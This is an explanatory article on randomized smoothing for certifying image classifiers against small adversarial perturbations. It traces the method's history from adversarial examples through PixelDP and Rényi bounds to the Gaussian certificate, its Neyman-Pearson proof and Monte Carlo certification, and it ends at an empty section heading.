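# Randomized smoothing: certifying classifiers by voting under random noise

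## Before 2019: adversarial examples and the first guarantees from noise

Randomized smoothing is a method for making a classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Smoothing builds a new classifier, the smoothed classifier g, from an ordinary one, the base classifier f. To classify an image, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the class that f gives most often. The vote shares shift only gradually as the image changes, however erratic f is. This makes it possible to prove that no change below a certain size alters the winning class. Researchers published the first such proofs in 2018.

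### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, became widely known in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They fooled neural networks by adding perturbations to images that a person could hardly see. They found each perturbation by searching for the change that most increased the network's error. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on different images.

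Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known adversarial example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They moved every pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by the smallest step an 8-bit file can store, choosing for each one the direction that raised the error of the image network GoogLeNet. The picture looks unchanged to a person, but GoogLeNet's answer went from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

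Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by the weighted sums that make up much of a network's computation. If a sum has n inputs and its weights have average size m, then shifting every input by a tiny amount s, each in the direction of its weight's sign, moves the sum by smn. For a colour photograph, n is in the hundreds of thousands, so tiny shifts can add up to a large change. Random shifts mostly cancel out, so they thought random noise would be a poor remedy. When they added it to the training images of a digit classifier, the network still got 86% to 90% of adversarial examples wrong, against 89.4% without the noise. Later methods also add noise when the classifier makes its prediction, which turned out to matter a great deal.

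Many other defences followed, and most of them failed. Their inventors typically reported a network as robust after the attacks known at the time had failed against it. Those attacks usually searched for adversarial examples by following the gradient, the direction in which the network's error rises fastest. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven seemed strong because they had accidentally made the gradient missing, random or numerically useless. This stopped the search but did not remove the adversarial examples. After repairing the gradients, they broke six of the defences completely and one partially. For defences that randomized the input, averaging the gradient over many random draws was enough.

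Athalye and colleagues explained this record by noting that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none can. The pattern continued after 2018. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that defences which inject noise into a network still often did little more than hide its gradients. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, describe the same cycle of new defences and new attacks, and research on adversarial examples continues in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). One early defence, adversarial training, did hold up. It puts adversarial examples into the training set, and it kept 47% accuracy under the 2018 attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures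 in ten classes. But surviving an attack is weaker than a proof, because a better attack may come.

### Threat models, norms and certificates

A proof of robustness needs a precise statement of what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this the threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness without one. In most work on smoothing, the attacker wants to change the predicted class to any other, knows everything about the classifier except the random draws it will make, and can add to the input x any perturbation δ up to a given size.

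The size of a change is measured by an Lp norm, and the choice of norm matters. The table compares two changes to a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, which has 150,528 entries, with values scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Norm | What it measures | One entry moved from 0 to 1 | Every entry moved by 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of entries changed | 1 | 150,528 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 1 | about 590 |
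| L2 | Euclidean length of the change | 1 | about 1.5 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 1 | about 0.004 |

The right-hand column shows a change like the one in the panda example, tiny in L-infinity but very large in L0. Stickers on a stop sign, which Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) also illustrate in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, instead change a few entries by a lot. Most results on smoothing use L2. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, illustrate its scale with a change of 1.0, which can move one pixel by the full 255 levels, ten pixels by 80 each, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8.

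A certificate is a proof that the prediction stays the same everywhere within a stated set around an input. When that set is a ball in some norm, its radius is called the certified radius R. A certified prediction may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and certifies to radius r or more. No attack within the threat model, including attacks nobody has invented yet, can reduce accuracy on the test set below that figure.

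By 2018 several groups could compute certificates directly from a network, but only for networks of modest size. Cohen and colleagues recount that exact methods, which determine whether an adversarial example exists, had reached about 100,000 activations (the network's internal values), and only on networks whose training limited what they could learn. Conservative methods, which may decline to certify a safe input, scaled further, but none had reached ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes that was the standard test for large models. The global versions gave very loose bounds on expressive networks. The local versions had to track the effect of every allowed change through every layer, which took more computation as networks grew, and each new type of layer needed its own analysis. One leading method could not yet handle batch normalization, a standard component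 of large image networks. Its largest released model for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, had two convolutional layers and classified 79.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 96.3% for an ordinary undefended network.

### Voting under noise, without proofs

The idea of a vote came from an observation about where adversarial examples lie. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) altered a handwritten 0 in nine ways, so that a network classified it as each of the other nine digits. They then sampled 10,000 random points from a small hypercube around each altered image, and the network classified most of those points as 0. Each altered image was just across the boundary between two classes, and most of its neighbourhood was still on the correct side.

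They turned this into a classifier by taking a majority vote over random points in the cube. They chose the widest cube that did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Strong targeted attacks, which had always succeeded against the plain network, now succeeded less than 20% of the time on MNIST (handwritten digits) and less than 7% on CIFAR-10. In their own tests, however, doubling the perturbation to push further past the boundary brought the success rate back up to 64% on MNIST. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (2018) then introduced an attack that looks for adversarial examples whose surroundings are also misclassified, and the vote misclassified these examples.

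In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017), Liu and colleagues put the noise inside the network, using extra layers that add a random vector to their input. Each draw of the noise acts as a slightly different network, so combining many draws gives the benefit of an ensemble without storing multiple networks. Storing 100 copies of AlexNet, an early image network, would take 24 gigabytes. This method too was a heuristic, and neither proposal offered a way to calculate how much noise would stop an attack of a given size.

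### PixelDP: a guarantee borrowed from privacy

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, found the missing link in an unexpected place. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about a database without exposing any one person's record. A randomized procedure A satisfies it, with parameters β and γ, if for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

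$$P(A(d)\in S)\;\le\; e^{\beta}\,P(A(d')\in S)+\gamma .$$

When β and γ are small, someone who sees the output can barely tell which of the two databases produced it. PixelDP, the method of Lecuyer and colleagues, treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. It replaces the condition that two databases differ in one record with the condition that two images lie within distance L of each other. A small perturbation barely changes the output of a classifier that is private in this sense.

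The proof begins with averages. Let $A_k(x)$ be the score, between 0 and 1, that the noisy network gives to class k. The average of such a quantity equals the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of the probability that it exceeds t. Applying the privacy inequality at every t gives, for any δ of size at most L,

$$E[A_k(x)]\;\le\; e^{\beta}\,E[A_k(x+\delta)]+\gamma ,$$

and the same holds with x and x+δ exchanged. So the average score of the leading class k can fall no lower than $(E[A_k(x)]-\gamma)/e^{\beta}$, while a rival i can climb no higher than $e^{\beta}E[A_i(x)]+\gamma$. The leader keeps its place if its floor lies above every rival's ceiling, which rearranges to

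$$E[A_k(x)]\;>\;e^{2\beta}\max_{i\neq k}E[A_i(x)]+(1+e^{\beta})\gamma .$$

When the noise is added directly to the image, a standard result on privacy shows that Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma = L\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\gamma)}/\beta$ is enough, provided β is at most 1. The experiments used β = 1 and γ = 0.05, so σ has to be about two and a half times the attack size L, and in a two-class problem the leading class needs an average score above roughly 0.90.

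Any computation on the output of a private procedure is itself private, so the guarantee holds regardless of the type or number of layers after the noise. This let PixelDP avoid the obstacle that had stopped direct certification. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues avoided training a large network from scratch by placing a small noisy autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) in front of Inception-v3, a published model, and briefly fine-tuning the pair. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 77.5% to 68.3%. Certified accuracy was 59% for L2 changes smaller than 0.09, the first guarantee of its kind on ImageNet.

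The inequality holds with certainty, but the certificate depends on chance because nobody can compute a large network's average scores exactly. The program estimates them from repeated random draws, typically about 300 per certificate.

A radius of 0.09 is small. It allows a single pixel value to change by 23 levels out of 255, and a perturbation like the one in the panda example is more than fifteen times as large in L2 norm. The same paper suggests that the true robustness was greater. Under a strong attack of L2 size 0.5, the network designed for attacks of size 0.1 still classified more than 60% of images correctly. Either the attack missed adversarial examples or the proven radius was much smaller than the true one.

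### A sharper bound from Rényi divergence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, showed that the proof was giving away a good deal. They worked with the vote itself. In the notation that later became standard,

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\,P\big(f(x+Z)=c\big),\qquad Z\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where Z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the noise level, in every entry. Write p_A for the probability of the winning class and p_B for that of the runner-up.

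In place of the privacy inequality they used the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which comes in a family indexed by an order t > 1. For two Gaussians with the same σ whose centres lie a distance L apart, it equals $tL^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Running f on the samples cannot increase it, so the vote at x and the vote at x+δ differ by at most that amount. Li and colleagues then asked how large the divergence has to be before the winner can change. The cheapest route brings the top two classes to a tie and rescales all the others in proportion. Comparing the two quantities gives a certified radius of

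$$R=\sup_{t>1}\;\sigma\sqrt{-\frac{2}{t}\log\big(1-p_A-p_B+2M_t\big)},\qquad M_t=\left(\frac{p_A^{\,1-t}+p_B^{\,1-t}}{2}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-t}} .$$

Suppose f returns the leading class on 90% of noisy copies and the runner-up on the other 10%. PixelDP's argument, with the best choice of β and γ, certifies a radius of about 0.39σ. The Rényi bound certifies about 1.03σ for the same classifier and noise. This fits simulations by Li and colleagues, in which their radius was more than twice PixelDP's whenever the top two classes were far apart, as they usually are in practice. They also derived a bound for L1 changes under Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise.

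The improvement made smoothing competitive with direct certification on small images. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues certified 65.6% of test images against L2 changes of up to 36/255 (about 0.14), with 80.5% accuracy on unaltered images. The best rival they compared against, a cascade of networks trained for provable robustness, certified 58.7%, with 68.8% accuracy on unaltered images. On MNIST, the cascade certified more images at radius 1.58, 74.6% against 69.0%, but was much less accurate on unaltered digits.

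Li and colleagues also noticed that their classifier withstood real attacks better than their bound guaranteed, and acknowledged that the bound might not be tight. Cohen and colleagues confirmed this a year later by showing that a classifier smoothed with Gaussian noise is always more robust than either guarantee indicates. Each proof relies on a single inequality about how much two shifted Gaussians can differ, and uses nothing else about the shape of the noise. Neither proof settled the exact worst case. Suppose f returns the winning class on 90% of the noisy copies of x, and nothing else is known about f. The exact worst case is the lowest that share can fall when an attacker moves x by a given distance.

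## 2019: the Gaussian certificate and why it cannot be improved

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues worked out this exact worst case for Gaussian noise. A class with 90% of the vote at x keeps at least 78% after a move of 0.5σ, at least 61% after a move of σ, and at least 50% after a move of 1.28σ. In a two-class problem the winner therefore cannot change within 1.28σ of x, a larger radius than either earlier bound gives.

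### The theorem

Let f be any function that assigns a class to each input. It can be a deep network, a decision tree or a procedure that itself involves chance. With p_A and p_B as before, the smoothed classifier g returns the same class at x + δ for every change δ whose L2 length is less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a draw from the standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below a, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of draws fall below 1.28. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero, and smaller probabilities give negative values, so a weak runner-up adds to the radius.

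With two classes, p_B equals 1 − p_A. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula shrinks to

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

When σ = 0.5 and f returns the winning class on 90% of noisy copies, R is about 0.64. It rises to about 1.16 at 99% and about 1.55 at 99.9%. The radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1, but slowly. An infinite radius would need a vote of exactly 100%, which is possible only if the classifier returns the same class practically everywhere, because Gaussian noise can land anywhere in the input space.

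The theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B. This matters because a program can only estimate the vote by sampling, so it has to use bounds. Cohen and colleagues used 1 minus the bound on p_A as the bound on p_B, so the short formula works for any number of classes. They had noticed that the remaining votes tend to go to a single runner-up, in which case this substitution reduces the certified radius only slightly. The reduction can be large when the vote is scattered. If the winner has 40% of the vote and no rival has more than 10%, the full formula certifies a radius of 0.51σ and the short one certifies nothing.

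### Why the worst case is a half-space

The proof for two classes, A and B, uses noisy copies of an original input and an attacked one. Let x be an input where A wins, let δ be an attack, and let Z be the Gaussian noise. The noisy copies are X = x + Z and Y = x + δ + Z. They have Gaussian distributions of the same width, with centres a distance ‖δ‖ apart. The classifier f splits the space into a region where it returns A and a region where it returns B. We know only that X falls in the A region with probability at least p_A. We need to find the lowest possible probability that Y falls in that region.

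Imagine building the worst possible A region out of small pieces of space. Each piece contributes some of the X cloud, which the region needs in order to reach p_A, and some of the Y cloud, which the attacker wants to keep out. The best pieces for the attacker are the ones where Y is thin compared with X. The ratio of the two densities at a point z is

$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^{T}(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

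This expression depends on z only through δᵀ(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack, so moving z perpendicular to δ does not change it. The attacker therefore does best by taking every point up to some flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and none beyond it. This region is a half-space, H, and the corresponding classifier is linear.

No region T that contains at least p_A of the X cloud has a smaller share of Y than H. Compared with H, T leaves out some points inside the boundary and includes some beyond it, and the points it adds must hold at least as much of X as the points it leaves out. The density ratio is higher everywhere beyond the boundary than anywhere inside it, so this exchange can only raise the region's share of Y. The same argument applies when f is random and a point belongs to the region only part of the time.

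This result is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, from 1933. It concerns tests that decide which of two distributions produced a single observation. Among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, the most powerful one sets a threshold on the ratio of the two densities. A classifier that gives A to most of X and B to most of Y amounts to a test for telling X from Y. So an attacker cannot shift the vote faster than the best test can distinguish X from Y, whatever network is used.

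It remains to find the boundary. Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ. H contains exactly p_A of the X cloud if its boundary lies a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x. The centre of the Y cloud is closer to that boundary by ‖δ‖, which gives

$$P(Y\in H)=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

Class A wins at x + δ as long as this probability is above one half, that is, when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the boundary lies 0.64 from x. An attack of that length centres the Y cloud on the boundary, with half the cloud on each side.

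With more than two classes, Cohen and colleagues use the lemma twice, once for the winner and once for a rival. The winner's share after the attack is at least the quantity above. A rival that starts with share p_B gains the most when its region is a half-space on the far side in the direction of the attack, so its share after the attack is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Requiring the winner's lower bound to exceed the rival's upper bound and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the full formula. The formula has a factor of one half because the attack can lower the winner's share and raise the rival's at the same time.

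The formula does not include the number of entries in the input, which can look suspicious. In a 224 by 224 colour image with σ = 0.5, the noise vector has a length of about 194, more than 150 times the radius that a 99% vote certifies. Cohen and colleagues suggest that large random changes drown out a small adversarial one. The proof makes this more precise by showing that only the part of the noise along the attack δ, which has standard deviation σ, hides the shift. Nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to δ and has no effect on the comparison. Several proofs from 2020 address the separate question of whether larger images can tolerate larger σ.

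### What "cannot be improved" means

Cohen and colleagues also proved a converse. If p_A and p_B add up to at most 1, then for every change δ longer than R, some base classifier has exactly those probabilities at x, but its smoothed version returns a different class at x + δ. The half-spaces from the proof provide such a classifier. Nobody can therefore certify any change longer than R from p_A and p_B alone, so the set of changes that Gaussian smoothing provably withstands given only these probabilities is exactly an L2 ball.

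The converse is a weaker statement than "the certificate equals the true robustness of the network". For a given change δ, it constructs a classifier that fails there, and a different δ requires a different classifier, with its boundary facing a different way. A trained network is one particular function, and it need not have a flat boundary at the worst possible place and angle.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the certificate does equal the true robustness. Such a classifier returns one class where wᵀx + b is positive and the other where it is negative. Its boundary is flat, so most of the noise cloud around x always lies on the same side as x, and the smoothed classifier g is identical to f. If D = |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖ is the distance from x to the boundary, the vote share is Φ(D/σ), and the certificate is

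$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\Phi(D/\sigma)\big)=D .$$

The noise level σ cancels out, so the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary. A slightly longer step in the right direction changes the class.

At the other extreme, the true radius can be infinite while the certified radius is arbitrarily small. Cohen and colleagues construct such a case with inputs that are single numbers and σ = 1. For example, suppose f returns B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, about 46% of the noisy copies land in the interval, so A wins with 54% and the certified radius is only 0.1. But moving x in either direction puts fewer noisy copies in the interval, so A's share rises. A therefore wins at every input, and no attack of any size can change the answer at x = 0. This can't be inferred from the 54% vote alone, because a linear classifier produces the same vote at a point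 0.1 from its boundary.

Certifying more than R therefore requires knowing more about f than its vote at x. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) gives a simple example. The worst-case classifier switches abruptly from one class to the other at its boundary. If f instead produces a score between 0 and 1 that provably changes only gradually with the input, it cannot switch abruptly, and the bound improves. Researchers have tried several other kinds of information since 2020.

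### A proof from the slope of the vote

Later in 2019, two groups independently found a more general form of the result. One was Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. The other was Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*. Let h be any score between 0 and 1, and let ĥ(x) be its average over noisy copies of x. If h is 1 where f returns class A and 0 elsewhere, ĥ(x) is simply A's vote share. For any two inputs x and x′,

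$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))-\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x'))\big|\;\le\;\frac{\|x-x'\|}{\sigma}.$$

A function is Lipschitz if some constant limits how fast it can change, and here that constant is 1/σ. At x, the transformed vote shares of the winner and the runner-up are Φ⁻¹(p_A) and Φ⁻¹(p_B). An attack of length ‖δ‖ can lower the winner's by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount. The two therefore cannot meet until 2‖δ‖/σ equals their gap at x, which happens when ‖δ‖ reaches the certified radius R.

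Salman and colleagues prove the inequality with calculus. Take σ = 1 and a direction u of length 1, and write p for ĥ(x). The slope of ĥ in that direction is the average of h(x + Z) · uᵀZ. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(ĥ) is this average divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian. Among all scores h whose average is p, the slope of ĥ is largest when h is 1 where uᵀZ is largest and 0 elsewhere, which is again a half-space. That largest slope is exactly φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so the slope of Φ⁻¹(ĥ) is at most 1, or at most 1/σ for a general noise level.

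Transforming the vote share by Φ⁻¹ allows larger certified radii than bounding the raw share directly. Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler bound, in which the raw share changes by at most √(2/π), about 0.80, for each σ the input moves. That bound can never certify more than 0.63σ, even for a unanimous vote. The smallest valid constant is half as large, but using it would only raise the limit to 1.25σ. The raw share can change quickly when the vote is evenly split but only slowly when it is nearly unanimous, so a single limit on its slope is far too cautious for nearly unanimous votes. Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0 and 1 by just enough to make the worst-case slope the same everywhere.

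Levine and colleagues derive the inequality from the half-space lemma of Cohen and colleagues. Because the lemma deals with functions that return 0 or 1, they replace a score such as 0.7 with a random function that returns 1 with probability 0.7. The average under noise stays the same, and half-spaces then bound it from above and below. They wanted the result for saliency maps, which rate how much each pixel mattered to a network's decision. It let them certify that pixels near the top of the ranking stay near the top when an attacker alters the image.

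Because the inequality covers graded scores as well as votes, researchers can use it for outputs other than classes. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies it to encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a list of numbers for other models to use. The inequality also places smoothing in a larger family of methods that certify a radius using a Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes networks whose layers have a known Lipschitz constant. In these networks, the gap between the top two scores, divided by a fixed multiple of the constant, is a certified radius. The Gaussian certificate has the same form, with Φ⁻¹ of the vote shares as the scores, but its constant comes from the noise rather than the design of each layer. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a faster way to obtain the vote shares, still starts from the Gaussian formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

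### Results on ImageNet, and the price of noise

Cohen and colleagues tested the certificate with ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. For each of three noise levels σ, they trained one copy on images with that level of noise and used it to certify 500 ImageNet test images at the same σ. The table gives their results as percentages of the test images. The "unaltered" column gives the smoothed classifier's accuracy with no attack, and the others give its certified accuracy at each L2 radius.

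| σ | Unaltered | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

The best results at radii 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 were 49%, 37%, 19% and 12%. A shorter table in the same paper pairs the 19% with σ = 0.50 and 57% accuracy on unaltered images, but the full results show that it belongs with σ = 1.00 and 44% accuracy. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would get 0.1%. With only 500 images, sampling error alone is about two percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring entries mean little.

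PixelDP's 59% was for a radius of only 0.09. At almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, the classifier with σ = 0.25 certified 49% at a radius more than five times as large. The underlying networks differed, so not all of this gain comes from the theorem. Cohen and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-50 without smoothing, and its accuracy under attack was well below the smoothed classifiers' guaranteed accuracy.

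The table shows a trade-off in the choice of σ. For a given vote share, doubling σ doubles the radius, so more noise lowers the share needed to certify a given radius. Certifying a radius of 0.5 takes 97.7% of the vote at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.50 and 69.1% at σ = 1.00. But f has to classify the image with that noise added, and noise destroys detail that distinguishes one class from another. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on unaltered images and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 11 points. It also allowed some images to be certified at radii where the σ = 0.25 classifier certified none.

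The zeros in the table arise because no finite sample can establish a vote of exactly 100%. With the 100,000 noisy copies per image that Cohen and colleagues used, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even if every copy gets the same class.

Results on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier got 77% of unaltered images right and certified 42% at radius 0.5, 25% at 0.75 and none at 1.0. With σ = 1.00, it got only 47% right, but certified 34% at radius 0.5, 28% at 0.75 and 22% at 1.0. Since σ was the same for every input, whoever set up the classifier had to decide in advance which sizes of attack mattered most, and accept lower accuracy on unaltered images in exchange for larger radii.

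### The gain over the earlier bounds

To isolate the effect of the theorem, Cohen and colleagues applied all three bounds to the same ImageNet classifier, with σ = 0.25. Their bound certified more images than either of the others because its formula gives a larger radius for the same votes. The next table shows the radius each bound certifies, in multiples of σ, when all the votes that don't go to the winner go to the runner-up.

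| Winner's share of the vote | PixelDP | Rényi bound | Gaussian certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 0.55 | 1.91 | 2.33 |
| 99.9% | 0.57 | 2.58 | 3.09 |

Across this range, the Rényi bound gives a radius between a sixth and a fifth smaller than the Gaussian certificate does. PixelDP's radius barely grows once the vote passes 99%, because the limit on β caps it at 0.57σ even for a unanimous vote. The smaller differences also affect whether many images can be certified. For example, a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25 is 2σ. The Gaussian certificate reaches it with 97.7% of the vote, the Rényi bound needs about 99.3%, and PixelDP's argument cannot reach it with any share.

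### How much slack remained on a real network

The theory leaves open how far a trained network's true radius extends beyond R. Cohen and colleagues tried to measure this by attacking their σ = 0.25 ImageNet classifier. For each image that it classified correctly and certified at radius R, they searched for an adversarial example within 1.5R and within 2R. The attack took 20 steps, each in the direction that most increased the network's error averaged over 1,000 noisy copies, and pulled the result back whenever it left the search radius. It succeeded 17% of the time within 1.5R and 53% within 2R.

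For about half the images, the certificate was within a factor of two of the true radius, which is close for a method that uses only the network's vote. For the other 47%, either the smoothed classifier was more robust than that or the attack was too weak to find an adversarial example. Some of the gap also comes from sampling, since the program computes R from a cautious estimate of p_A.

There is good reason to suspect the attack. Cohen and colleagues themselves noted that it did not optimize quite the right quantity, and Salman and colleagues identified the problem. The attack maximized the average error over noisy copies of the input, where the error is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class. Suppose two noisy copies have scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Lowering the 0.1 to 0.001 raises the average error sharply, by 2.3. But the average score falls only from 0.50 to 0.45, and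 no vote changes, because the second copy already voted for a wrong class.

Salman and colleagues averaged the scores before taking the logarithm, so that their attack targeted the smoothed classifier directly. On the CIFAR-10 models of Cohen and colleagues, accuracy under attack moved closer to the certified accuracy as the attack used more noisy copies per step, up to 128. The attack would probably have succeeded more often on ImageNet too, which makes 17% and 53% low estimates of how often an adversarial example lay just outside the certified ball.

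## From 2019: estimating the vote by sampling, and what it costs

The theorem turns a vote share into a radius, but nobody can compute a neural network's vote share exactly. Cohen and colleagues called this the one major drawback of smoothing. The vote share p_A is the probability that x plus random noise lands in the region where f returns class A. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that region lies in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and no formula describes its boundary. Even a grid with two values per dimension would need 2^150,528 runs of f. The only practical way to estimate p_A is to run f on many noisy copies of x and count how often it returns A. In 2019 this took about 100,000 runs per image, and later work has studied how many of them were needed.

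### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Cohen and colleagues gave one procedure for predicting with the smoothed classifier and another for certifying it. The first, PREDICT, finds the class g returns at x. It runs f on n noisy copies of x and takes the two classes with the most votes. If those two were equally likely, each of their votes would be a fair coin toss, so PREDICT computes the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. If that probability is at most the failure probability α, it returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains. PREDICT therefore returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α.

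With α = 0.001 and votes for only two classes, PREDICT abstains unless the top class gets at least 67 of 100 votes, or about 51.7% of 10,000. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per image and reached 65% accuracy, close to the 67% it reached with 100,000.

An attacker who cannot change PREDICT's answer can still make it abstain. Near the edge of the certified ball, class A may keep only slightly more than half the vote, which is too close to half for PREDICT to rule out a tie. Cohen and colleagues noted that a stricter certificate could require a margin. By the half-space formula, keeping A's share above a level q shortens the radius by σΦ⁻¹(q). For q = 67% the reduction is 0.44σ, and even at that share PREDICT would abstain about half the time with 100 copies.

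The second procedure, CERTIFY, works as follows:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent class as the guess for A.
2. Run f on n fresh copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes k for A.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A from k and n.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The fresh copies matter because when a class is chosen for its high count in a sample, that count probably overstates its true share of the vote. CERTIFY fixes the class before the second count begins, so chance in the first sample cannot inflate the second count. A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm, because the wrong class has at most half the true vote. Its lower bound will exceed one half with probability at most α, so CERTIFY will almost always abstain.

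The lower bound comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It is the value $\underline{p}$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,\underline{p}^{\,i}(1-\underline{p})^{n-i}=\alpha .$$

If the true share p_A were below the lower bound, A would get k or more votes with probability less than α. The bound is one-sided because overestimating p_A could make the certified radius too large, while underestimating it only makes the radius smaller than it could have been. For example, if A gets 99,000 of 100,000 votes, the bound is 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ, instead of the 2.33σ that an exact share of 99% would give.

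CERTIFY uses 1 minus this lower bound on p_A as its upper bound on p_B, so it needs only one confidence bound and can use all of α for it. With probability at least 1 − α, it either abstains or returns a class and radius that are correct for g. This guarantee applies to each input separately and assumes exact arithmetic and perfectly random noise.

### The ceiling on the radius

Suppose f returns A on every one of the n copies. If A's true share is p, this happens with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to α gives a lower bound of α^(1/n), so the largest radius that n copies can certify is

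$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

The table gives this ceiling for α = 0.001, together with the radius for a class that gets 99% of the votes.

| Noisy copies n | Lower bound after a unanimous vote | Ceiling | Radius after a 99% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 1.35σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.98σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 2.21σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 2.29σ |
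| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.31σ |

The ceiling on the certified radius rises very slowly as n, the number of copies, grows. Even when all n copies vote the same way, the true dissenting share could be as high as about 6.9/n, and Φ⁻¹ becomes large only when that share is extremely small. Certifying a radius of 3σ takes at least 5,100 copies, 4σ about 218,000 and 5σ about 24 million. Cohen and colleagues give roughly 100,000 for 4σ, which is correct only to an order of magnitude. The zeros in their ImageNet results come from this ceiling.

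Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra copies than certifying a larger radius. With 100,000 copies, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy hardly depended on α.

### What certification cost in 2019

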